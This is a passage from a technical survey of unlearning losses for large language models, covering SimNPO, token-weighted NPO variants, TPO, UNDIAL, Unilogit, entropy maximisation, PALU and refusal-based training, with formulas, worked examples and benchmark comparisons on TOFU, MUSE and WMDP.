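$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

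where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The margin γ demands a further fall in probability. Raising it lowered utility in their tests, so they normally leave it at zero.

With γ = 0 and p for the answer's probability, the loss on one example is (2/β) log(1 + p^(β/|y|)). Differentiating the logarithm gives p^(β/|y|)/(1 + p^(β/|y|)), multiplied by the gradient of (β/|y|) log p. The β cancels, and the gradient is the GA gradient times

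$$W'=\frac{2}{|y|}\cdot\frac{p^{\beta/|y|}}{1+p^{\beta/|y|}}$$

For the two 10-token answers above, with β = 2.5, the power p^(β/|y|) is e^(−0.25), or 0.78, for the more probable answer and e^(−10), or 0.000045, for the other. The weights are about 0.88 and 0.0001 before multiplying by 1/|y|. SimNPO therefore gives the less probable answer almost no weight from the first step, whereas NPO would give both answers a weight of 1 at that step.

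The factor 1/|y| changes the balance between long and short answers. The gradient of log p is a sum over tokens, so at the start of training with NPO, a 50-token answer contributes roughly five times as much gradient as a 10-token answer. With SimNPO, the two contribute about the same amount if the model gives their tokens similar probabilities. SimNPO also needs a larger β, because the formula divides β by the answer's length. On TOFU, Fan and colleagues searched values from 1.5 to 5.5 for SimNPO and from 0.05 to 0.2 for NPO.

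SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves of the split forget set, and its utility was 0.57, compared with 0.49 for NPO. The main comparisons below use a cross-entropy retain term for both methods.

| Test | Before unlearning | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU 5%, utility | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 10%, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| TOFU 10%, utility | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
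| MUSE News, answers on forget set (lower is better) | 62.9 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| MUSE News, leakage in % (0 is ideal) | −98.7 | 108.9 | 72.9 |
| MUSE News, answers on retain set (higher is better) | 54.3 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| MUSE Books, answers on retain set (higher is better) | 67.0 | 23.7 | 48.3 |

The largest gain is on the Harry Potter books, where SimNPO kept about twice as much of the retain knowledge as NPO and neither model could continue the novels word for word. SimNPO does less well on the news articles. It still answers more of the forget-set questions than a retrained model, which scores 33.3, and its leakage is far above zero, which means that its loss on the news passages has become abnormally high. On the biosecurity questions of WMDP, both methods reached 26 per cent, about chance, while MMLU fell from 59 per cent to 48 with SimNPO and 44 with NPO.

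Fan and colleagues also found that the NPO model sometimes repeated itself or inserted stray German words such as "Hinweis", while the SimNPO model more often gave a plausible but made-up answer in the usual form. On one question about an author's style, both models produced little except the word "running".

SimNPO removes the reference model and divides by response length, and the results don't fully separate the effects of these two changes. As β goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each example's loss divided by its length. With a retain term, that method had much better forget quality than ordinary gradient difference, so dividing by length accounts for some of the improvement by itself. The comparison doesn't include a loss that divides by length but keeps the reference model, which would help show how much of the gain comes from removing the reference model.

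A synthetic experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of removing the reference model, since it can hold length fixed. Fan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Because they knew the true transition probabilities, they could measure exactly how far the model's predictions had moved. When all the sequences had 20 steps but the model had seen only one of the two forget groups in training, NPO made the model forget the two groups less evenly than SimNPO did for the same damage to the retain chains. The length factor is the same for every sequence here, so it can't explain the difference, and the natural candidate is SimNPO's lack of a reference model.

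### The G-effect

Wang and colleagues approached NPO's weights from another direction, by asking which updates do harm. Their gradient measurements of GA and NPO use a quantity they call the G-effect:

$$e=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_f(D_f;\theta)$$

Here R is the ordinary prediction loss on some data D, and L_f is the forget loss. To a first approximation, a training step of size η changes R by −ηe, so a good forget loss should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a zero or positive one on all other data.

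A model with two parameters shows why this could be possible. Suppose the gradient of the prediction loss is (3, 1) on the forget set and (1, 2) on the retain set. The gradient of the GA loss is then (−3, −1), which gives a G-effect of −10 on the forget set and −5 on the retain set, so GA harms performance on the retain set as it forgets. A forget loss with gradient (−2, 1) would have G-effects of −5 on the forget set and 0 on the retain set. It would forget half as fast but, to first order, would not change performance on the retain set.

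Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the G-effect ignores the curvature of the loss and that likelihood can be a misleading measure of what a model knows. None of the forget losses they examined kept the G-effect on retained data at zero or above throughout, and they recommend adding a retain term to all of them.

### A weight for each token

NPO's weights looked useful but crude in this analysis, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the trouble was having one weight for a whole answer. They tried three losses that weight each token separately. All have the form

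$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\sum_i w_i\,\log p_i$$

where p_i is the current model's probability for token i of the forget text, given the tokens before it. Write q_i for the reference model's probability of the same token. The weights are

$$\text{WGA: } w_i=p_i^{\alpha}\qquad \text{TNPO: } w_i=\frac{2p_i^{\beta}}{p_i^{\beta}+q_i^{\beta}}\qquad \text{WTNPO: } w_i=\frac{2p_i^{\beta+\alpha}}{p_i^{\beta}+q_i^{\beta}}$$

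Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) counteracts the factor 1/p that makes GA so destructive. With the weight held constant at each step, the gradient for a token is p^(α−1) times the gradient of p, so α = 1 cancels the factor exactly and a larger α makes the update shrink sooner as p falls. WGA needs no reference model. Token-wise NPO (TNPO) applies NPO's weight to single tokens. Weighted TNPO (WTNPO) multiplies the two weights, because Wang and colleagues saw TNPO start to damage performance on retained text late in training when β was small.

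The settings that Wang and colleagues used for 5 per cent of TOFU (α = 5 for WGA, β = 4 for TNPO, and α = 1.5 with β = 5 for WTNPO) give these weights:

| Token | WGA | TNPO | WTNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started at 0.9, still 0.9 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Started at 0.9, now 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Started at 0.2, still 0.2 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.09 |

The last row shows reference-model bias again, at the level of tokens. TNPO starts by giving full weight to a token that had low probability even before unlearning, while WGA gives it very little.

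Wang and colleagues compared the losses on TOFU with a KL retain term. They preferred to measure forgetting by extraction strength, which scores how readily the model can still reproduce an original answer. It should be low on the forget set and high on other text. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 5 per cent of TOFU's authors, NPO scored 0.08 on the forget set and 0.17 on retained questions. WGA scored 0.005 and 0.47, TNPO 0.016 and 0.50, and WTNPO 0.006 and 0.46. Utility was 0.53 for NPO and about 0.64, the model's original score, for the other three. Wang and colleagues recommend WGA as the default because it does about as well as WTNPO and has only one setting to tune.

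The methods rank differently on forget quality. On this task, its logarithm (nearer zero is better) was about −10 for NPO, −16 for WGA, −21 for WTNPO and −32 for TNPO. TNPO's figure equals that of the model before any unlearning. NPO also did best of the four when Llama-2-7B had to forget 10 per cent, though it did worst at 1 per cent and at all three forget-set sizes on the smaller Phi-1.5. Extraction strength, unlike forget quality, rewards removing as much as possible, which is the goal Wang and colleagues set. For someone who wants to undo the effect of particular training examples, the Llama results count in NPO's favour.

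The token weights are also hard to interpret. In an answer about an author who won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", TNPO gave small weights to some tokens in the prize's description and a relatively large one to "his". WTNPO's weights were even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this was a flaw in the weighting or a difference between models and human readers.

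### Sparing the ordinary words

Another approach is to choose in advance which words to forget. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, divide each forget answer into unwanted words, such as the city where an author was born, and general words, such as "the" and common phrases. For TOFU, they asked ChatGPT to list the words that directly answer each question. The Harry Potter novels were too long for that, so on MUSE they used DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts a hidden word from its context. Words that DistilBERT predicts correctly count as general, and the rest count as unwanted.

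Restricting NPO to the unwanted words only slightly reduced the damage to utility. On 5 per cent of TOFU, without a retain term, ordinary NPO cut the utility of Llama-2-7B from 0.76 to 0.11, while the restricted version cut it to 0.21. (Zhou and colleagues' utility scores run higher than those in other papers.) Forget quality was 0.96 with both. The loss on the general words rose even though the restricted objective didn't push it up, presumably because the same weights produce both kinds of word.

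Zhou and colleagues therefore made two further changes, and call the result targeted preference optimisation (TPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,(z_{\text{ref}}-z_\theta)\right)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(\text{general words}\mid x)\right]$$

The last term is ordinary training on the general words. In the first term, z is the logit of an unwanted token, averaged over all such tokens in the answer. The loss therefore compares logits, whereas NPO compares probabilities, and the model can reduce this term only by lowering the token's own logit. In the three-token example with logits 2, 1 and 0, cutting the answer's logit to 0 gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The other two tokens keep their old ratio, which they do not under GA.

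These are the scores on 5 per cent of TOFU, as forget quality and then utility.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, no retain term | Llama-2-7B, with retain term | Llama-3.2-3B, with retain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.96, 0.11 | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.22, 0.60 |
| NPO on unwanted words only | 0.96, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.56 | 0.71, 0.44 |
| TPO | 0.96, 0.67 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.61 |

Word selection alone has mixed effects. With a retain term, it greatly improved NPO's forget quality on both models but considerably reduced the smaller model's utility. Without a retain term, it reduced NPO's forget quality on the smaller model from 0.63 to 0.02. TPO's gain is more consistent on TOFU than on MUSE. On the news articles, TPO's leakage was −6 per cent, closer to zero than that of any other method with a retain term, but TPO still scored 54.7 on the forget-set questions, compared with 31.7 for a retrained model.

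How well selection works also depends on what picks the words. Zhou and colleagues got better results with ChatGPT than with DistilBERT, and they warn that the approach may not suit WMDP, where the dangerous knowledge is spread through a text rather than concentrated in a few words. Two papers try to avoid using an outside selector. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns the selector from the forget and retain losses. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) scores tokens by attribution and uses the scores as weights in GA, WGA, NPO or RMU. Its strictest version trains only on a chosen fraction of the tokens, which deliberately increases each one's effect on the update, so one should compare any gain from selection with the gain from simply increasing the step size.

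### Can one do without the reference model?

NPO's reference model only determines how fast the push to forget fades. Nothing in NPO's loss rewards staying close to the original model, so the retain term has to keep the unlearned model near it. This weakens one criticism of SimNPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often veers away from the original model and loses a lot of utility even with a retain loss, and attributes this to the lack of any term to control the deviation. But NPO's loss has no such term either, and Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO and NPO moved away from the original model at a similar, roughly logarithmic rate on TOFU.

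SimNPO has no reference model to compare against. *LACUNA* (2026) notes that SimNPO's weight therefore depends only on the likelihood the current model assigns to the answer. Likelihood is an imperfect guide to memorisation, because a bland sentence can be likely under a model that was never trained on it, and a string of rare names can be unlikely under a model that was. SimNPO will keep lowering the likelihood of the bland sentence and may have little effect on the names. NPO's reference model doesn't solve this, since it was also trained on the forget set.

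NPO has beaten SimNPO in some direct comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues used each method with a retain term to unlearn 5 per cent of TOFU, NPO had a forget quality of 0.22 and SimNPO 0.00 on both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. SimNPO had the higher utility, by 0.71 to 0.56 on the first model and 0.61 to 0.60 on the second. On the MUSE news articles, their SimNPO model forgot much less than Fan and colleagues' had. Its score for continuing passages word for word fell from 56 to 35, while Fan and colleagues had reached 2.

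The weight on the retain loss probably explains much of this conflict. Zhou and colleagues write their objective with equal weights on the forget and retain losses. Fan and colleagues searched retain weights of only 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO on these benchmarks, and 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO on TOFU. Dividing by answer length makes SimNPO's forget gradient much smaller, so a retain term that suits NPO can overwhelm it. If this explains the result, NPO's win shows that SimNPO is sensitive to a setting users have to choose, which is a practical drawback, but it is little evidence about the value of a reference model.

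WGA is better evidence that a forget loss can work without a reference model, at least when the aim is to remove as much as possible. Yang and colleagues take a middle course, comparing each token's probability with a quantity computed from the current model's predictions, so the comparison changes during training. When they put a frozen reference model back into their loss, the trained model forgot less and its overall quality fell. Results were also worse when they kept the changing comparison but dropped the token-level form of the loss.

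## What happens when only the answer tokens are suppressed?

SimNPO and the token-weighted versions of NPO change how hard training pushes on an answer, but they set no target for the tokens that take its place. Most of the losses in this section do set one. They lower the probability of each known answer token and also fix what the rest of the distribution should look like. The simplest of them, the unlikelihood loss, is an exception, but it shows how a push can fade without any reference model. For an answer token with probability p, the loss is

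$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\log(1-p)$$

It is 2.30 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.01, and it cannot fall below zero. The push on the answer's logit z is the derivative of the loss with respect to p, multiplied by the derivative of p with respect to z:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z}=\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p)=p$$

A step of size 1 therefore lowers the answer's logit by 0.9 when its probability is 0.9, and by 0.01 when its probability is 0.01. Gradient ascent would lower the logit by 0.1 and 0.99 in the same two cases. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, six steps on the unlikelihood loss reduce the answer's probability from 0.67 to 0.09, and the next step would lower its logit by only 0.09. After six steps of gradient ascent, the probability was already down to 0.001.

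The loss solves the problem of when to stop, but as with GA, the token that was originally second most likely gains the most probability. After six steps, it has 80 per cent of the total.

### Editing the model's own predictions

Distillation trains one model to match another's predictions. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match an edited copy of its own original predictions. It runs the original model over the forget text, subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the actual next token at each position, and applies softmax to get a target distribution q. It then minimises the cross-entropy between q and the model's current predictions. Because q is fixed, this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from q to the model's predictions.

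The gradient on each logit is the token's current probability minus its target probability, so it shrinks to zero as the model reaches the target. GA and NPO have no such end point, which Dong and colleagues consider the main cause of the two methods' instability.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the first is the answer. Its odds are 9 to 1. Subtracting γ from its logit divides the odds by e^γ, so γ = 3.3 divides them by about 27 and lowers the answer's probability to about 0.25. The other three tokens share the remaining 0.75 in the same proportions as before.

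| | Answer | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Target | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.15 |

The runner-up is now the most likely token. Dong and colleagues intend this, and it makes sense for their main test, where the aim is to stop a model reciting passages word for word. It is less suitable for removing a fact. If the answer is "doctor" and the runner-up is "physician", the model will state the same fact with a different word.

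Dong and colleagues tested the methods on passages from a public collection of texts that the GPT-Neo family of models had memorised. They measured how much the model's continuations overlapped with the true text, and how closely its ordinary writing resembled human writing, using a score called MAUVE. The smallest GPT-Neo model started at 0.20 on overlap and 0.72 on MAUVE. When each method had roughly halved the overlap, NPO scored 0.69 on MAUVE, UNDIAL 0.67 and GA 0.12. When pushed harder, NPO reduced the overlap to 0.04 but its MAUVE fell to 0.03, while UNDIAL with γ = 10 reduced the overlap to 0.02 and kept a MAUVE of 0.45. Raising γ to 30 changed little. UNDIAL is therefore much harder to overdo than NPO, though its MAUVE still fell substantially and its perplexity, used as a measure of fluency, rose from 17 to 66.

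A single γ also suits some tokens better than others. With γ = 3.3, a token that starts with a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.79 and remains the most likely token. With γ = 10, that token falls below 0.01, but one that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.0004.

### Unilogit

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove γ by choosing the answer's probability directly. They want it to be 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, because that is what a model with no information would give it. Let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The new logit z̃ has to satisfy

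$$\frac{e^{\tilde z}}{e^{\tilde z}+S}=\frac{1}{|V|}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde z=\log\frac{S}{|V|-1}$$

In other words, the answer's exponentiated logit becomes the average of the others. With four tokens, 1/|V| is 0.25, the target in the table above. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so the answer's target is about 0.00003. A runner-up at 0.05 would then rise to 0.50.

Unilogit differs from UNDIAL in two further ways. It trains with reverse KL, which puts the current model's distribution first and so penalises the model mainly for giving high probability to a token that is unlikely under the target. If the answer starts at 0.90 in a vocabulary of 32,000, the reverse divergence is about 9.0 and the forward divergence is about 2.3. Unilogit also recomputes the target from the current model at every step. Vasilev and colleagues reason that if unlearning is working, the current model should be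 closer to a retrained model than the original was, and so should provide a better target.

Because Unilogit recomputes its target by copying the current model's logits for every token except the answer, its loss on a token depends only on the answer's probability. The loss moves the logits in the same direction as GA or the unlikelihood loss, but with a different strength, and it stops when the answer's probability reaches 1/|V|. UNDIAL's fixed target also pulls the other tokens' probabilities back towards their original proportions if training disturbs them. Unilogit relies on the retain term for this.

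Vasilev and colleagues compared the methods on the MUSE news articles, on RWKU (a benchmark of knowledge about 100 famous people) and on product listings from eBay. Each cell below gives the score on the forget set, which should be low, followed by the score on related material the model should retain.

| Test | Before unlearning | NPO | UNDIAL | Unilogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE News, Llama 2 7B | 63.3, 55.0 | 59.4, 50.6 | 56.0, 48.6 | 52.4, 50.9 |
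| RWKU, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4, 77.5 | 19.3, 60.0 | 57.2, 65.5 | 20.4, 65.7 |
| RWKU, Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.8, 53.9 | 27.9, 43.6 | 39.1, 50.3 | 27.8, 47.6 |
| eBay listings, medium-sized seller | 89.3, 80.8 | 13.4, 75.0 | 15.1, 75.9 | 0.2, 78.2 |

Unilogit has the best balance in every row, but some of its margins are small. On the news articles, a gentler NPO run scored 58.1 and 53.0, almost the same as a gentler Unilogit run at 57.6 and 53.1. None of these runs came close to the retrained model's 33.9 on the forget questions, and Unilogit's leakage was about −99.7 per cent, hardly different from −99.8 before unlearning. On 10 per cent of TOFU, NPO had slightly better utility and Unilogit slightly better forget quality, but none of the three methods reached the 0.05 threshold.

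Tuning may also have helped Unilogit on RWKU, where Vasilev and colleagues searched over learning rates for UNDIAL and Unilogit but took the settings for other methods from earlier papers. That could explain part of the gap between Unilogit and NPO, but not UNDIAL's failure to forget. Unilogit can also collapse, as in another run on the same eBay seller, where the score on neighbouring listings fell to 25.8.

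One of their examples shows the runner-up taking the place of the suppressed answer. They asked the unlearned models which collection of novellas marked Stephen King's first big move away from horror. The UNDIAL model still gave the right answer, *Different Seasons*. The NPO model produced a confused reply about Stephen Hawking. The Unilogit model named *Four Past Midnight*, another of King's collections. That reply hides the fact, but a user would have no way to know it was wrong.

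Vasilev and colleagues also measured how far the targets were from a retrained model's predictions on 100 samples of news text. UNDIAL's targets were no closer than the original model's predictions, while Unilogit's got closer as training went on. UNDIAL probably did no better because it also lowers the probability of ordinary words, which a retrained model would still predict with confidence. Unilogit does this too, which Vasilev and colleagues list as a limitation. Dong and colleagues tried a version of UNDIAL that applies the loss only to nouns and named entities.

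### Flattening the distribution

One way to stop the runner-up from winning is to make all the tokens equally likely. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, minimise the KL divergence between the model's prediction and a uniform distribution U at every position in the forget text, including the question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ME}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(P_t\,\|\,U)\right]$$

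T is the number of tokens in the text and P_t is the prediction at position t. Since D(P‖U) equals log |V| minus the entropy of P, minimising this loss maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The loss lies between zero and log |V|, which is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it cannot diverge as GA's does.

Entropy maximisation differs greatly from Unilogit in a real vocabulary. Suppose again that the answer starts at a probability of 0.90 and that three other tokens, at 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, hold nearly all the rest. Unilogit's target raises those three to about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, giving an entropy of 1.0. Entropy maximisation would continue until the entropy reached 10.4 and all tokens were equally likely.

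Yuan and colleagues accept that this is a poor imitation of a retrained model, but they don't think a retrained model is a good ideal, because it makes things up. They had GPT-4o judge the answers that TOFU's retrained model gave about authors it had never seen, and GPT-4o classed 74 per cent as hallucinations. Someone who asks a company to delete their data may not be happy with a model that invents facts about them, so Yuan and colleagues prefer a model that guesses at random, as an untrained model would.

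They tested the loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20 real people to forget, adding a cross-entropy retain term. Utility on questions about other people fell from 0.61 to 0.49 with entropy maximisation, and to 0.21 with NPO and the same retain term. Their measure of forgetting, which averages several kinds of mismatch with the original answers, was 0.93 for entropy maximisation and 0.68 for NPO. It doesn't include fluency on the forget questions, so random tokens count as a success. This fits their goal, but it makes the score weak evidence of whether a user would find the replies acceptable.

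Entropy maximisation also preserved the model's utility when Yuan and colleagues removed 1 per cent of TOFU ten times in succession, whereas NPO reduced it to near zero within a few requests. They attribute NPO's failure to using the already damaged model from the previous request as the reference for each new one. Keeping the original model as the reference stabilised NPO, but it would also mean keeping a copy of the data that people had asked to have removed.

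Entropy maximisation was less successful in tests by Vasilev and colleagues, where it reduced the RWKU forget score only from 68.4 to 68.1 and removed nothing from the eBay listings. Borrowed settings may again be the cause, since the loss clearly can make a model forget, but these results suggest that users have to tune the loss for each task.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) applies the same idea to a much smaller set of outputs. Its method, DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions), asks the model multiple-choice questions about the person to forget and minimises the KL divergence between its probabilities for the choices and a flat distribution, which is 0.25 each when there are four choices. The paper contrasts this with obfuscation, which trains the model on false facts to hide the true one and so usually teaches it one wrong answer at a time. A model could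 meet the flat target by giving flat answers to every question, so the retain loss uses an equal number of questions about other people and compares the model's choices with the original model's. The forget loss directly constrains only the choice among the listed options, so the effect has to carry over to open questions.

### Flattening only part of it

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, argue that most of the work in full entropy maximisation is wasted. Their method, PALU, first uses a language model to find the sensitive words in each answer, much as Zhou and colleagues did for TPO. It then acts only on the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, on the view that a model that cannot start a name will not finish it. At those positions it minimises

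$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in \text{top }K}(z_i-c)^2$$

The sum runs over the K tokens that were most likely under the reference model, z_i is the current logit of token i, and c is a common target. Zhai and colleagues got the best balance by setting c to the average of the current model's logits over the whole vocabulary. If the top three logits are 8, 5 and 4 and that average is 0, training moves all three towards 0. The three tokens become equally likely and lose most of their combined probability to the rest of the vocabulary. PALU uses a KL term to keep predictions for the ordinary words in the answer close to the reference model's, and it leaves the later tokens of each sensitive phrase alone.

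Zhai and colleagues chose K = 5,000 and the first three tokens of each phrase after finding that larger values added almost nothing. Their results on 5 per cent of TOFU are listed below, with forget quality first and utility second. PDU is an earlier method that maximises entropy over the full vocabulary.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.63, 0.59 | 0.63, 0.60 |
| TPO | 0.63, 0.59 | 0.72, 0.59 |
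| PDU | 0.002, 0.51 | 0.52, 0.57 |
| PALU | 0.71, 0.62 | 0.92, 0.62 |

With K = 1, the loss lowered only the most likely token, and utility collapsed to about 0.0001. Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that suppressing one token is inherently unstable, because the probability shifts to synonyms. That explanation doesn't fit the result very well, since a shift to synonyms would make forgetting less effective, while utility measures the model's answers about other people and the world. TPO and Unilogit also act mainly on the answer's logit, and they usually preserve much of the model's utility. The collapse may have more to do with this particular loss at K = 1 than with single-token suppression in general.

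PALU also suppresses the forget examples too much if the aim is to match a retrained model. In membership inference attacks, the model gave these examples a lower probability than text it had never seen. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack based on loss scored 0.14 after PALU and 0.36 on the retrained model. Because PALU skips the later tokens of a sensitive phrase, a prompt that supplies the first few might still draw out the rest.

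### Does suppressing the answer remove the knowledge?

In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to lowering the probability of designated answer tokens. A question and its answer are only a sample of the model's knowledge of a subject, and the same knowledge can come out in other words. Lowering the probability of one answer also doesn't control where the freed probability goes, which they blame for gibberish and invented facts. One could suppress synonyms too, but somebody would have to choose them, and a bad choice could leave knowledge in place or damage knowledge worth keeping.

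Their alternative scores the whole set of logits with a quantity from physics called free energy:

$$E=-T\log\sum_{v\in V}e^{z_v/T}$$

T is a temperature, which can be set to 1. For logits 2, 1 and 0, the free energy is then −2.41. Yang and colleagues treat low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer and high energy as a sign that it lacks one. Their training loss penalises forget texts whose energy is below one margin and retain texts whose energy is above another. It also includes ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set. Both margins are computed from the original model, using the lower half of its logits for the forget margin and the upper half for the retain margin. When the trained model answers a question, a filter averages the highest token energies in the reply. If the average exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the reply with a refusal from a list of templates.

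Free energy does not in general measure how uniform a model's predictions are, although *Distinguishable Deletion* describes it that way in its conference listing summary. Subtracting 5 from each of the logits 2, 1 and 0 raises the free energy from −2.41 to 2.59 but leaves every probability unchanged. A model could therefore satisfy the energy loss and trigger the filter without forgetting anything. Entropy doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the probabilities.

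In practice, the training changed the model's predictions. On 10 per cent of TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, the energy method scored 9.6 for erasure, compared with 6.6 for NPO and 7.3 for WGA. The erasure score includes the probability of a reworded answer. The energy method also left retained knowledge almost at its original level.

The experiments support part of the objection. Yang and colleagues had a language model grade the quality of replies to the forget questions. NPO scored 1.0 and WGA 0.7, compared with 6.1 for the original model. Suppressing an answer without specifying a replacement does seem to produce bad text. They also found that SatImp, another method that weights tokens separately, changed the energy of some forget examples far more than others. The energy method's score of 8.7 for language is weaker evidence, because its filter, which the older methods lacked, caught every forget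 question, so the grader was rating refusal templates.

There is less support for the claim that suppressing designated tokens leaves the knowledge in the model. WMDP is a reasonable test of this, since its questions don't appear in the forget set. NPO reduced biosecurity accuracy to 26.5 per cent and SatImp to 25.5, about the same as the energy method's 25.7 and close to chance. The energy method reduced cybersecurity accuracy somewhat further, to 27.4 per cent, compared with 30.7 for NPO and 29.6 for SatImp. Its MMLU score was 52.6, compared with 51.5 for SatImp, but the reported spread on each figure is about 2.5 points.

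The comparisons also leave out the methods that would best test the objection. UNDIAL, Unilogit, entropy maximisation and PALU all set a target for the tokens that replace the answer, and entropy maximisation already works on the whole distribution. Yang and colleagues compared their method mainly with variants of GA and NPO, so their results support controlling the rest of the distribution more than they support using free energy to do it.

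## What happens when the model is trained to refuse instead?

A model trained only to suppress an answer often replaces it with gibberish or an invented fact. The losses in this section train it to give a particular reply instead, usually some form of "I don't know". Yuan and colleagues, who also turned to entropy maximisation to avoid invented facts, warn that a believable false answer can spread, and that the person it concerns may have to reveal the truth to correct it. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget a famous singer's legal guardianship, then asked about an incident that came before it. The models trained with gradient difference and NPO invented other scandals.

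### A fixed refusal

The simplest method, IDK (for "I don't know"), comes from Maini and colleagues. It keeps the forget questions but replaces each answer with one drawn at random from a list of 100 refusals, and then trains with ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\;y'\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\right]$$

D_IDK is the list of refusals, and y′ is the refusal drawn from it. As in ordinary training, the updates shrink as the model learns. Suppose the first token of the true answer has probability 0.90 and the first token of the refusal has probability 0.001. A step of size 1 raises the refusal token's logit by 0.999 and lowers the answer token's by 0.90. Once the refusal token's probability reaches 0.95, the same step raises its logit by only 0.05.

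IDK trains the model to predict each word of a refusal from the question and the refusal's earlier words, but it doesn't train the model on what should follow the opening of the true answer. For example, if a user asks who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials (Bridget Bishop) and gets the model to say "Bridget", nothing in the loss directly stops "Bishop" from coming next. This probably explains why Yuan and colleagues found that refusal training barely changed the probability of the original answers on TOFU, even though the model had stopped giving them. Their measure averages over the tokens of an answer, each predicted from the correct tokens before it, so a change at the first token has little effect on the average.

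DPO can also teach a refusal, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. It pushes the true answer's probability down, but its loss depends only on how far the gap between the two log-probabilities has widened. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the refusal from −50 to −2 without changing the true answer's. The weight on the gradient then falls from 0.5 to 0.008, so training on that example almost stops. A true answer with a log-probability of −1 would still be more likely than the refusal.

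FLAT, a method from 2024, contrasts the forget answer with a template answer, such as a refusal. It needs neither a reference model nor retain data, which makes it useful to a developer who has no suitable retain text. FLAT scores each answer by the average probability of its tokens. Training raises the template's score and lowers the forget answer's, and the experimenter chooses a divergence, such as KL, that sets how the two scores enter the loss. Nothing in the loss directly protects the answers to other questions, so how well the model retains them depends on how far training goes.

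### Why the refusal spreads

A model that learns to refuse some questions may start to refuse similar ones. Yuan and colleagues saw this on TOFU when they used IDK with a cross-entropy retain term to forget 5 per cent of the authors. The overlap between the model's replies and the true answers fell almost as fast on the retain questions as on the forget questions, because the model refused most questions in both sets.

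They blame the retain term, which is meant to keep the right answer likely but doesn't specifically make the refusal unlikely. Raising the probability of the right first token does take probability from the refusal, though, because the probabilities at any one position add up to 1. But the loss gives that token no more weight than any of the other tokens in the answer, of which there are perhaps thirty, even though the first one largely decides whether the model answers or refuses.

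Their remedy is the answer preservation (AP) loss, which compares a right answer y with a refusal y′ on each retain question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r,\;y'\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

This resembles DPO with the roles exchanged and no reference model, since it prefers the real answer and rejects the refusal. The gradient raises log π(y|x) and lowers log π(y′|x), both with the weight

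$$W=\frac{1}{1+\left(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_\theta(y'|x)\right)^{\beta}}$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and the answer's log-probability is −2. If the refusal's log-probability is −42, W is 0.02 and the term has very little effect. If unlearning raises the refusal's log-probability to −7, W grows to 0.38. The protection therefore strengthens as the refusal becomes more likely. IDK+AP adds this term to the IDK loss and uses no other retain term.

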